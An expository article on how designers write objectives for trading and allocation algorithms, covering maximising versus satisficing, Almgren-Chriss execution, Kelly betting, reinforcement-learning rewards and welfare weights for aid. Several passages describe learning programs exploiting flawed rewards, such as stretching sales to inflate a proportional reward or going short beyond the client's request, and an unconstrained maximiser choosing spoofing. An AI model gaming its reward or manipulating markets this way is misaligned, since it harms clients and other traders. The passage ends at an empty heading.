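# Maximising and satisficing as design targets for trading and allocation algorithms

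## What an objective is and which choices it contains

An algorithm that trades shares or allocates scarce goods needs an objective, which is the quantity its designers build it to raise or lower, written as a formula or a reward. The objective turns a loose aim, such as a good price or a fair share, into arithmetic that a machine can carry out. The algorithm can maximise, by choosing the available option with the highest score, or satisfice, by accepting an option whose score reaches a set level, even if a better one exists. Mid-twentieth-century economists took maximising as the standard of rational choice, and the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing as an alternative in the 1950s.

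A broker uses a program to sell a large block of a client's shares before the market closes. The program decides how many shares to offer and when. A transplant service uses another program to choose which patient on the waiting list to offer a donated liver, which keeps for only some hours. Before either program can start, somebody has to write down what counts as doing the job well.

### Judging acts by their outcomes

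Designers usually give trading and allocation algorithms a consequentialist objective, which scores actions only by their outcomes. The term comes from moral philosophy, where consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. On this view, a past promise matters only because of the effects of keeping or breaking it.

Calling a theory consequentialist leaves most of its content open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* points out that even the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas would be consequentialist. Classic utilitarianism, the best-known version, combines eleven separate claims, including that pleasure is the only good, that goods add up to a total, that similar benefits to different people count equally, and that only the best available act is right. Most pairs of these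 claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others.

The designer of a trading or allocation algorithm makes four choices when setting its objective: which outcomes to measure, how to score and combine them, how hard the algorithm should search for a high score, and which actions to forbid regardless of their score.

The choice of outcome is harder than it looks, because designers can seldom measure the thing they care about. They use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. If $g(s)$ is how good an outcome $s$ really is, the objective contains some other function of the outcome:

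$$m(s)\ \text{in place of}\ g(s)$$

The designer hopes that the measure rises and falls with the good it stands for. For the liver program, the good might be the years of life that a transplant adds. Nobody can observe those years before the operation, so the program has to use something available on the day, such as an estimate, based on blood tests, of how soon a patient will die without a new liver.

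### Scoring outcomes for one person and for many

A utility function gives each outcome a number, $U(s)$, for one decision-maker, who can then compare risky choices by their average. An action rarely leads to one certain outcome, so the calculation weights each number by the probability $P_a(s)$ that outcome $s$ follows from action $a$. The sum is the action's expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} P_a(s)\,U(s)$$

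The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose that staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. The walker should then take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A designer who has only ranked the outcomes has therefore not yet decided what the program will do under uncertainty.

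Money is not always a good measure of utility. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper could not, even though the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average to both. An objective can include this kind of caution through risk aversion, the rate at which it gives up average gain for less uncertainty.

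Where an outcome touches many people, the designer needs a welfare function, a rule that combines their results into one number for the whole distribution. With $u_i$ for the result of person $i$, it has the form

$$W(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n)$$

The simplest welfare function adds up everyone's results. Another takes the lowest result, so the score rises only when the worst-off person gains. If two patients need the same liver, the sum favours the one who would gain more years from it, while the lowest-result rule may favour the one closer to death. Both rules assume that one patient's number means the same as another's. That assumption has no basis if utility only records what each person prefers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, nothing makes Alice's 10 equal to Bob's 10. Counting years of life avoids this problem but requires deciding that a year is worth the same to everybody.

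Being consequentialist is different from having a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a chooser's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if they meet certain conditions. One condition, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, is that the chooser can rank any two gambles. But a chooser can judge actions by their consequences without meeting those conditions, according to a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. For example, someone who compares actions only by their worst possible outcomes is judging by consequences without using probabilities.

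### Searching for a high score, and limits that no score can buy off

Write $f(a)$ for the score of an action, whatever went into it, and $A$ for the set of available actions. A maximising algorithm chooses an action $a^*$ such that

$$f(a^*) \ge f(a)\ \text{for every}\ a\ \text{in}\ A$$

A satisficing algorithm accepts an action that meets a weaker test:

$$f(a) \ge \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold at which a result counts as good enough. A maximiser needs information or a proof that covers every alternative, while a satisficer needs information only about the option it is evaluating.

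A constraint is a limit that an action may not break, whatever score it would earn. If $C$ is the set of permitted actions, the algorithm must choose so that

$$a \in C$$

A penalty discourages an act without ruling it out. If the designers of the share program subtract points whenever it misleads other traders, a large enough gain in price will outweigh the penalty. Similarly, a consequentialist who ranks violations of rights as worse than any loss of happiness would still allow some violations in order to prevent others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. A flat ban rules out the act regardless of what it would gain or prevent. Such bans belong to deontology, the family of moral theories that judge acts by rules. A program that scores outcomes but may choose only among permitted acts is therefore consequentialist in its scoring but not in its limits on action.

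### Simon's case for good enough

Satisficing began as a claim about how people choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the available options and can calculate which is best. This requires attaching a pay-off to every possible outcome, ranking all the pay-offs consistently, and either knowing what each action will lead to or putting definite probabilities on the possibilities. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this in situations of any complexity. They lack the information and computing power, and Simon wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fitted the capacities they do have. According to McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the project went back to a 1953 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Simon introduced the word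 "satisfice" in a companion paper of 1956, writing that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise.

The philosopher Byron explains in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that Simon made two simplifications. He reduced the scale of utilities to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and he had the chooser look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which removes the need for probabilities. A chooser who cannot see all the options at once can also use the same threshold as a stopping rule, examining options one at a time and taking the first that meets it.

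Simon's main illustration, which is close to the share program, is a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. Offers of 16,000 and 25,000 would both satisfy him, and he would prefer 25,000, but Simon pointed out that he may never have both to choose between. He must accept or reject each offer before the next arrives. If he knew the odds of every future offer, he could calculate the ideal acceptance price for each day, which equals the average price he would get by holding out. Without that nearly complete information, he will start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in, until one meets it.

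Simon used chess to illustrate how much computing satisficing can save. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each player from the middle of a game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. In each of the two positions he tried, looking only for a clearly winning line and stopping at the first one found meant examining fewer than 100 lines.

The threshold can change during the search. Simon called it the "aspiration level", a term from psychology, and suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. This makes it likely that the search will eventually end. A chooser who fails to find a satisfactory option can also widen the search. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) includes both adjustments in a computer model of managers looking for better plans. The chooser also doesn't need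 to combine everything into a single score. Someone comparing jobs can set one threshold for salary and another for climate without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

Economists could reply by including the cost of searching in the objective and maximising that, as George Stigler did in 1961. Simon had already objected that choosers do not in general know these costs. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has developed Simon's ideas, later added that working out the best moment to stop can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem, as Wall recounts. Defenders of maximising can still hold that the best choice within limits of time and money is the standard, even for people who fall short of it. Byron considers this the most defensible version of their view.

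Later research shows where Simon's argument holds. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the options, outcomes and probabilities are known. It can do better when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or when there are too many options for any machine to find the best one. Simon also extended his argument to computers, suggesting in 1955 that looser definitions of rationality might help with problems far beyond the reach of existing or prospective machines.

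### One instruction, several programs

In an invented example, the broker's client has a million shares, priced at 50 dollars at the opening, and says only "get a good price". The market's average price over the day is equally likely to be 50.70 or 49.30 dollars, and the program has three plans.

| Plan | Price received if the market rises | Price received if it falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
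| Sell everything in the first hour | 49.70 | 49.70 | 49.70 |
| Sell evenly through the day | 50.60 | 49.20 | 49.90 |
| Sell evenly while posting large fake buy orders to lift the price | 50.90 | 49.50 | 50.20 |

Selling quickly costs more in price impact (the price movement caused by the trader's own orders), but it removes the uncertainty about prices over the rest of the day.

A program that maximises the average price with no restrictions posts the fake orders, a trick traders call spoofing. If spoofing is forbidden, the same program sells evenly. If the ban stays but each plan is scored by its worst case, the program sells everything in the first hour, because the worst case is then 49.70, compared with 49.20 for selling evenly.

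Changing only the outcome being measured can reverse the cautious program's choice. Some clients judge a broker by the gap between the price they received and the market's average price that day. Selling evenly always ends up 10 cents below that average, while selling in the first hour could end up a dollar below it, so the cautious program goes back to selling evenly. The client may still end up with 49.20, because this measure leaves out any drop that affects the whole market.

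The result also depends on how long the program searches. Suppose it satisfices, with a threshold of 49.60 on the average price and spoofing still forbidden. Both remaining plans pass, so it takes whichever it examines first. If that is the quick sale, the client gives up an average of 20 cents a share, or 200,000 dollars on the block, for a negligible saving in computation, since there are only two plans to compare.

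If the block is split into 100 lots and a six-and-a-half-hour trading day into five-minute slots, there are about 10<sup>51</sup> ways to place the lots, too many for a program to try one by one. The program can instead solve for the best schedule in a model where prices behave simply, or look for an acceptable schedule in a more realistic model. Simon described this choice in his Nobel lecture of December 1978 and held that neither approach is better in general.

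## Writing the objective of a trading algorithm

In the invented example, several programs fitted the instruction "get a good price". To narrow them to one, the designer chooses what counts as the result, then how heavily to penalise risk, and then the period over which to measure both.

### Profit or shortfall

An investment fund's program can sensibly aim at profit, because it decides what to buy and sell. A broker's program only carries out a decision that the client has already made. If the client bought the shares years ago at 30 dollars, a sale at 49 shows a large profit however clumsily the program trades. Designers therefore usually compare the program's result with the price at the moment the order arrived. For a sale of $X$ shares with a starting price of $S_0$, the result is

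$$C = X S_0 - \text{revenue from the sale}$$

Traders call $C$ the implementation shortfall, a name that André Perold introduced in 1988. Hasbrouck (2018) illustrates it with a strategy that makes 2.00 dollars a share on paper, using closing prices. A trader who follows it pays 22.10 and receives 23.80, for a profit of 1.70, so the shortfall is 30 cents a share. In the broker's case, the price starts at 50 dollars and a million shares sell at an average of 49.90, so the shortfall is 100,000 dollars.

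The main alternative benchmark is the market's volume-weighted average price over the trading period. Hendricks and Wilcox (2014) point out in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution* that this compares the program with the average trader. The comparison leaves out market-wide falls. It also makes the program's results on a very large order look better than they are, because the order's own poor prices pull the average down.

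Implementation shortfall is a cost, so the program should make it small. The sign is easy to get wrong. *Optimal Execution Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, He and Yang, 2023) describes splitting an order to "maximize the implementation shortfall", which under the usual definition would mean selling for as little as possible.

### The Almgren-Chriss objective

Nobody knows the shortfall before trading starts, so the program has to weigh price impact against uncertainty about the price. In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) combine the two by minimising the expected cost plus a constant times the variance of the cost (its average squared distance from the mean).

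In the continuous-time form of their model, the program holds $x(t)$ shares at time $t$, starting with $x(0)=X$ and finishing with $x(T)=0$ at the deadline $T$. It sells at speed $v(t)=-dx/dt$. If the program doesn't trade, the price follows a random walk, $S(t)=S_0+\sigma B(t)$, where $B$ is Brownian motion, whose steps are independent and normally distributed, and $\sigma$ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the price change over one day. When the program sells, it receives $S(t)-\eta v(t)$ per share, so selling faster lowers the price it gets. The coefficient $\eta$ measures this temporary price impact.

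The revenue is the integral of price times speed. Subtracting it from $XS_0$ and integrating by parts gives

$$C=\eta\int_0^T v(t)^2\,dt-\sigma\int_0^T x(t)\,dB(t)$$

The first term is the cost of price impact. The second is the gain or loss on shares the program hasn't sold yet. If the program fixes its schedule in advance, the first term is certain and the second averages zero, so the mean and variance of the cost are

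$$E=\eta\int_0^T v(t)^2\,dt,\qquad V=\sigma^2\int_0^T x(t)^2\,dt$$

Selling can also push the price down permanently. If that drop is proportional to the number of shares sold, it costs the same under every schedule and has no effect on the choice. The objective is then

$$\min_{x}\;(E+\lambda V)=\min_{x}\int_0^T\left(\eta v^2+\lambda\sigma^2x^2\right)dt$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the risk aversion, in units of one over dollars. The program will pay up to $\lambda$ dollars of extra expected cost to remove one squared dollar of variance. By the calculus of variations, the best schedule must satisfy $x''=\kappa^2x$, and the only solution that starts at $X$ and ends at zero is

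$$x(t)=X\,\frac{\sinh(\kappa(T-t))}{\sinh(\kappa T)},\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\eta}}$$

where $\sinh z=(e^z-e^{-z})/2$. The constant $\kappa$ sets the urgency of the sale. It rises with risk aversion and volatility, and falls when selling quickly is expensive. With no deadline, the holding would shrink to about 37% of its starting size after a time $1/\kappa$. Extending the deadline far beyond that therefore changes little, because the program sells most of the shares early anyway.

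Halfway to the deadline, the fraction of shares remaining is $1/(2\cosh(\kappa T/2))$, where $\cosh z=(e^z+e^{-z})/2$. The table shows the results for four values of $\kappa T$, with expected cost and variance as percentages of their values when selling evenly.

| $\kappa T$ | Shares left at half-time | Expected impact cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 102% | 88% |
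| 2 | 32% | 119% | 66% |
| 4 | 13% | 201% | 37% |

Moving slightly away from even selling raises the cost by 2% but cuts the variance by 12%. Almgren and Chriss proved that this kind of favourable trade-off holds in general near the cheapest schedule, and concluded that in a certain sense nobody should ever sell evenly.

Suppose that selling the broker's million shares evenly over one day costs 10 cents a share on average, with a standard deviation of 70 cents. Moving to $\kappa T=2$ raises the average cost to 11.9 cents and cuts the standard deviation to 57 cents. The corresponding $\lambda$ is about $2.7\times10^{-7}$ per dollar. No client could supply that number, so it is easier to show them a table like the one above and let them pick a row. The designer can also cap the variance and minimise expected cost under that cap. Varying the cap produces the same family of schedules, so each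 cap corresponds to some $\lambda$.

Almgren and Chriss also considered value at risk, the cost that a sale has a chosen probability of not exceeding. At 95%, with normally distributed costs, it equals $E+1.645\sqrt V$, or about 125 cents a share for the even sale and 106 for the faster one. Under $E+\lambda V$, a block ten times larger follows the same schedule, because impact cost and variance both grow with the square of the block's size. Value at risk instead uses the standard deviation, which grows only in proportion to size, so impact matters relatively more for a large block and the program sells it more evenly.

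The formula depends on impact being proportional to trading speed, which its inventors regarded as the most doubtful part of the model. Later measurements suggest that impact rises less than proportionally. The objective still makes sense then, but a computer has to find the schedule numerically.

### Measuring risk once or again along the way

Under the Almgren-Chriss assumptions, recomputing a program's schedule every minute achieves nothing, because past price changes carry no information about future ones and money already lost doesn't affect the trade-off for the remaining shares. Recomputing the schedule at noon gives the afternoon half of the original plan.

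That result requires the program to reassess risk at each moment, counting only the part of the order still to be traded. Brokers' clients usually see performance measured over whole orders instead. For example, *Adaptive Arrival Price* (Almgren and Lorenz, 2006) describes reports from Banc of America Securities that showed the average and standard deviation of shortfall across completed orders. A program judged this way does better if it adjusts its later trading to the results of its earlier trading in the same order.

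An investor who penalises variance can prefer a plan that they will later want to abandon. Bet A pays 0 or 6 with equal probability, and bet B pays 1 for certain. If the investor values a gamble at its mean minus one-ninth of its variance, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. Playing A twice is worth 4. Playing A first, then switching to B after a win or repeating A after a loss, is worth 4.06, because the four equally likely totals are 0, 6, 7 and 7. But after the first bet, the investor would rather play A again whatever happened, so the plan works only if they commit to it.

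For a sale, the corresponding rule is to speed up when the price has moved in the seller's favour, spending some of the gain on price impact, and to slow down when the price has moved against the seller. Almgren and Lorenz warned against using this rule without extensive testing, because it amounts to cutting gains and letting losses run. If prices have any momentum, the losses can outweigh the improvement. Their example also gives a client a reason to look closely at how a broker reports results, since the reporting period changes what the best program does.

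### Exponential utility and where it parts from variance

Subtracting variance is a convenient way to penalise risk, but it penalises unexpected gains as much as unexpected losses. If bet A is offered as a free ticket and the penalty on variance is raised from one-ninth to one, the ticket scores 3 − 9 = −6. An algorithm maximising this objective would therefore decline the ticket, even though it cannot lose money.

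A utility function that always rises with money avoids this. The usual choice in this field is exponential utility, $u(R)=-e^{-\alpha R}$, where $R$ is the revenue or profit and $\alpha>0$ sets the risk aversion. Economists call its risk aversion constant because it doesn't depend on wealth, so a rich trader and a poor one with the same $\alpha$ treat the same gamble identically.

When $R$ is normally distributed, exponential utility leads to the same choices as mean and variance. The average of $e^{-\alpha R}$ for a normal variable has an exact formula, which Schied and Schöneborn (2008), in *Optimal basket liquidation with finite time horizon for CARA investors*, use to write

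$$\mathbb E[u(R)]=-\exp\left(-\alpha\,\mathbb E[R]+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}(R)\right)$$

This is largest when the expression in the brackets is smallest. Dividing that expression by $-\alpha$ shows that the program should maximise

$$\mathbb E[R]-\frac{\alpha}{2}\operatorname{Var}(R)$$

This is the Almgren-Chriss objective with $\lambda=\alpha/2$. A designer who copies a risk-aversion value from a paper that uses one convention into a formula that uses the other will set risk aversion too high or too low by a factor of two and get the wrong schedule.

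The mean-variance score matches exponential utility only when profit is normally distributed. If price steps are normal, a schedule fixed in advance produces normal profit, because the profit is a weighted sum of those steps. A schedule that reacts to prices generally does not. Schied and Schöneborn proved that when price steps are independent, a trader with exponential utility gains nothing from reacting to prices. The reactive schedule that Almgren and Lorenz found therefore improves the mean-variance score but lowers the exponential utility that the score was meant to approximate.

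When price steps are correlated, even the exponential trader has a reason to react to them. In *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Pu and Verrier (2026) study prices that follow fractional Brownian motion. The Hurst exponent $H$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how the steps are correlated. They are independent at $H=1/2$, while a rise tends to be followed by another rise when $H$ is higher and by a fall when $H$ is lower.

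They first show how a mean-variance trader ends up breaking a plan. An investor watches the price for one day, then takes a position for the second day in proportion to the first day's move. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two days' moves. The position that looks best after day one is larger than the one that looked best at the start, by a factor of $(1+\rho^2)/(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.5, it is two-thirds larger. This happens because the variance measured at the start includes uncertainty about the first day's move, which is gone by the end of that day. If $\rho$ exceeds about 0.58, an investor who revises the plan does worse, by the original measure, than one who never trades. Exponential utility avoids this problem because the objective is an average of utilities, so a plan that is best at the start remains best later.

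Garcin and colleagues then trained a small neural network to sell 1,000 shares worth $100,000 over five days. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. They converted each average utility into dollars by finding the certain loss with the same utility.

| Hurst exponent | Almgren-Chriss schedule | Network trained for that exponent |
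|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 996 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1,034 | 1,035 |
| 0.65 | 1,106 | 1,035 |

When price steps were independent, the network learned the fixed schedule, as the theory predicts. In the other cases it did better than the fixed schedule, but it had to be trained for the right exponent. The network trained for 0.65 did worse than the fixed schedule when the true value was 0.35, with an equivalent loss of 1,038 dollars. All these prices are simulated, and researchers still disagree about whether real share prices have this kind of memory.

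### Repeated bets: linear and logarithmic utility

Unlike a broker selling one block for one client, a fund bets its own capital repeatedly, and today's loss reduces what it can stake tomorrow. The size of each bet is therefore part of the fund's objective.

*The Kelly Criterion*, a Stanford web tutorial, uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. A player with 100 dollars who stakes one dollar on heads in each of 300 rounds expects to win 60 dollars. The player could also stake a fixed fraction $f$ of current wealth. Each round then multiplies wealth by $1+f$ with probability 0.6 and by $1-f$ with probability 0.4, so average wealth after $n$ rounds is

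$$W_0\,(1+0.2f)^n$$

Under linear utility, which counts every dollar equally, the player's goal is to make this average as large as possible. The average rises with $f$, so the player should stake everything in every round. After ten rounds, the average is 6.2 times the starting wealth. But a single loss wipes the player out, and the chance of winning all ten rounds is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. The whole average comes from the rare players who do so and end up with 1,024 times their starting wealth.

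Logarithmic utility leads to a different stake. It scores a doubling of wealth as exactly as good as a halving is bad, and it gives ruin a score of minus infinity. The expected gain in log wealth per round is

$$g(f)=0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/(1+f)=0.4/(1-f)$, so $f=0.2$. For an even-money bet won with probability $p$, the same calculation gives $f=2p-1$. At a stake of 20%, $g$ is about 0.0201, so wealth typically grows by about 2% a round. Over 300 rounds, a player with the expected 180 wins turns 100 dollars into about 42,000. The next table gives the results of four stakes over ten rounds, starting from 100 dollars.

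| Stake each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 122 | 116 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 148 | 122 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 216 | 98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 619 | 0 | Ruin |

The 20% stake is the Kelly stake, named after John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy line. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the line carries information.

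Growth is only one thing an investor might want. Ziemba (2016) lists maximising median wealth and reaching large goals quickly among the Kelly rule's good properties, and names the economist Paul Samuelson as a critic. But a long horizon does not by itself make logarithmic utility the right one. For a player who values every dollar equally, staking everything beats the Kelly stake by more after a thousand rounds than after ten. The table doesn't prove that player wrong, although very few people who saw it would choose the bottom row.

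The Kelly rule is also riskier than it sounds. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, name very large bets as its main disadvantage, because its risk aversion is one divided by current wealth, which is very small for a rich investor. For small gambles, logarithmic utility at wealth $w$ behaves like a mean-variance objective with $\lambda=1/(2w)$. In the broker's example, the schedule with $\kappa T=2$ would therefore suit a Kelly investor worth about 1.8 million dollars. A client whose entire wealth is the 50-million-dollar block would sell at an almost constant rate, with 49% of the shares left halfway through the trading period.

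Traders often stake half the Kelly amount or less, and uncertainty about the odds is a good reason to do so. With a true chance of 60%, half the Kelly stake still earns three-quarters of the maximum growth, while twice the Kelly stake loses money. Suppose the true chance is 55%, so the right stake is 10%, but the trader's estimate is correct only on average and is equally likely to be 50% or 60%. A trader who applies the Kelly formula to this estimate stakes nothing half the time and 20% the other half, for average growth of almost exactly zero. A trader who halves every stake averages about 0.25% a round. Halving works because it pulls an error-prone estimate of the edge back towards zero. It helps more if the trader picks the most attractive of many bets, since the estimates that look best tend to be too high.

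### Turning the objective into step-by-step rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score after each attempt, and preferably after each step. Garcin and colleagues gave the score only at the end, as the exponential utility of the whole sale. To separate skill from luck, they compared it with the utility expected from the Almgren-Chriss schedule on the same simulated price path. This leaves the objective unchanged, but the program has to learn which of a hundred decisions produced the result.

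A designer who wants feedback at every step can split the Almgren-Chriss objective into pieces. If the program sells $n_k$ shares at price $\tilde S_k$ in step $k$, which lasts a time $\tau$, and has $x_k$ left afterwards, a suitable reward is

$$r_k=n_k(\tilde S_k-S_0)-\lambda\sigma^2\tau x_k^2$$

The first part of the reward is the negative of the shortfall on the shares just sold, and the second is a penalty for the shares still exposed to price moves. If the schedule is fixed in advance, the rewards add up on average to $-(E+\lambda V)$. If the schedule reacts to prices, the rewards don't match this objective exactly, because the variance of a total also depends on the covariances between its parts. The step-by-step penalty leaves out the link between early gains and later impact costs that Almgren and Lorenz exploited.

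Small departures from this formula can train a program to trade badly. Many reinforcement-learning programs discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. In a trading day of 78 five-minute steps, a dollar of cost in the last step then counts for only 46 cents at the open. This gives the program an incentive to delay selling that is unrelated to the market. Training in a simulator that fills the last order at the quoted price, with no price impact, has a similar effect, because the program can avoid the cost of impact by waiting until the end.

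Designers normally force the program to finish by selling whatever remains at the deadline. Hendricks and Wilcox did this with a program that adjusted each slice of an Almgren-Chriss schedule based on trading volume and the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The program cut the average shortfall by up to 10.3% in a sample of South African shares. But every slice it trims while the spread is wide adds to the forced sale at the deadline, so the reward has to include the full cost of that sale.

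Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026), in *TT-DAC-PS*, wrote a reward partly to discourage long delays followed by a forced sale. They let $U(q)$ be the expected cost plus $\lambda$ times the risk of the $q$ shares still unsold, and paid the program for the proportion of $U$ that it removed in each step:

$$r_t=\frac{U(q_{t-1})-U(q_t)}{U(q_{t-1})}$$

Using proportions makes the reward comparable between cheap and expensive shares, but it also disconnects the reward from the original objective. Suppose $U$ grows with the square of the shares left, as it does in the Almgren-Chriss model. Selling everything in one step earns 1, while selling half and then the other half earns 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. A program can therefore raise its total reward by selling a fraction of the remaining shares at a time over more and more steps, and the formula does not include the price it receives for them.

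Other parts of the design limit the damage. Zaznov and colleagues capped the sale at each step, except the compulsory last one, at 1% of the original order. They then chose between versions of the trained program by measuring their shortfall on separate data. On records from ten US shares, the program had a lower average shortfall than the standard schedules and rival learning methods.

Even a reward that matches the objective exactly can produce behaviour the client didn't ask for. When prices had momentum, Garcin and colleagues' network sometimes sold more shares than it had. On one path, with the price falling from 100 to 85, it went 270 shares short and bought them back at the end, beating the fixed schedule by 2,483 dollars. On another, where an early fall reversed, it sold too soon and did 569 dollars worse than the schedule. When prices tended to reverse, it often kept about 200 shares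 for most of the five days and sold them in the final steps. Both strategies make sense under the simulated prices, and the exponential objective allows them. A broker whose client asked only for a sale would need a constraint such as $0\le x(t)\le X$ to prevent short positions and a limit on late selling.

Rewards for investment programs also have loopholes. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes programs trained on profit, on return and on return adjusted for volatility. Rewarding plain profit is linear utility again, and it favours the largest stake the rules permit. The Sharpe ratio, the best-known volatility-adjusted reward, divides average return above a safe rate by its standard deviation. Doubling a position financed at that rate doubles both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the program can't learn from this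 reward how much to stake. The ratio can also favour strategies that make small, steady gains but risk a rare large loss, if the training data don't include such a loss.

### Charging a market maker for its stock

A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread when other traders accept both offers. Buying at $49.99 and selling at $50.01 earns two cents a share. The two trades seldom happen together, so the market maker builds up a stock of shares in between. If it holds 10,000 shares and the price falls by ten cents, it loses $1,000, as much as it earns from buying and selling 50,000 shares.

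A program rewarded for profit alone may learn to speculate with that stock. The usual remedy is a charge for holding it:

$$r_t=\text{change in wealth}_t-\phi\,q_t^2$$

Here $q_t$ is the stock, which is negative if the program has sold shares it doesn't own, and $\phi$ sets the size of the charge. With $\phi=\lambda\sigma^2\tau$, this is the charge for unsold shares from the Almgren-Chriss objective. Because $q_t$ is squared, a large holding incurs a disproportionately large charge, but the program can still carry a small one. If $\phi$ is too high, the program pays other traders to take its shares, or quotes such poor prices that nobody trades with it.

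Bai and colleagues describe several variants of the reward. One, from 2018, reduces the reward for gains on the stock but counts losses in full, so the spread becomes the more dependable source of reward. Two others subtract an estimate of the variance of wealth or profit, and one of these worked with up to 100 bonds at once. The earliest program in their survey, from 2001, was also rewarded for the quality of the market, measured partly by the spread. This is unusual, because most trading rewards include no penalty for harm to other traders.

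## Writing the objective of an algorithm that distributes scarce goods

A trading program's reward usually covers one client or fund. A program that distributes cash, organs or fire engines affects many people, so its designer has to decide whose results to count. The designer must also decide whether to prioritise people by need or by expected benefit, how much extra weight to give the worse-off, and who sets that weight.

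### Whose results count

In 2020 the government of Togo, in West Africa, launched Novissi, an emergency scheme that paid people cash through their mobile phones. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped extend it to rural areas, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Applicants needed a phone and a voter card. In rural areas 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did, and people without phones could not be paid even with a perfectly accurate ranking of phone users.

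The designer also has to choose between counting households and counting people. If household $h$ has $n_h$ members and a total income of $Y_h$, an objective that counts every member equally is

$$\sum_h n_h\,W(Y_h/n_h)$$

A grant that raises the household's income by a small amount $\Delta_h$ adds about $W'(y_h)\,\Delta_h$ to this sum, where $y_h$ is income per head and $W'$ is the slope of $W$. Household size cancels out because a grant to a larger household gives each person less but reaches more people. The program therefore favours households with low income per head and a large total gain from the grant.

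Grants also affect some people who never receive one. In a Kenyan trial of cash grants, each dollar given out raised local economic activity by about 2.5 dollars, partly because recipients spent money at their neighbours' businesses. Leaving the neighbours out of the objective does little harm if they gain the same amount whoever gets the grant, but it can distort the ranking of possible recipients if some spend more locally than others.

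### Need, benefit and the weight between them

An algorithm can rank people by need, which puts the person with the lowest result first, or by benefit, which puts first the person whose result would rise most. The two rankings can differ sharply. For example, a course in running a small business does nothing for someone too ill to run one, however poor they are.

A welfare function can take account of both. Economists often use this family, in which $u_i$ is the result of person $i$ and $\rho$ sets the extra weight on the worse-off:

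$$W=\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

At $\rho=0$, the formula is the plain sum. At $\rho=1$ it would divide by zero, so the sum of logarithms, $\sum_i\ln u_i$, replaces it. As $\rho$ grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters. A small gain to someone at level $u$ has weight $u^{-\rho}$.

Suppose one grant can raise person A from 1 to 2 or person B from 4 to 7. B gains three times as much, but A is much poorer.

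| $\rho$ | Weight on a small gain at 1, relative to one at 4 | Score for helping A | Score for helping B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.29 | B |
| 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.56 | A |
| 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.11 | A |

The choice switches at a $\rho$ of about 0.84, and it also depends on where the scale starts. Multiplying everyone's result by ten doesn't change the choice, but adding ten makes B score higher under the logarithm, because 11 and 14 are proportionally much closer than 1 and 4. For example, a designer who leaves home-grown food out of income will get different priorities from one who includes it, even with the same $\rho$.

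Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, gives the usual argument for a positive $\rho$, which is that an extra dollar adds more to the wellbeing of a person with a low income. One could also argue that the worse-off deserve priority even when the gains in wellbeing are equal. A designer who has already converted dollars into wellbeing should apply a further $\rho$ only if they accept this second argument, because otherwise they count the greater value of a dollar to poorer people twice.

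### Finding the best allocation

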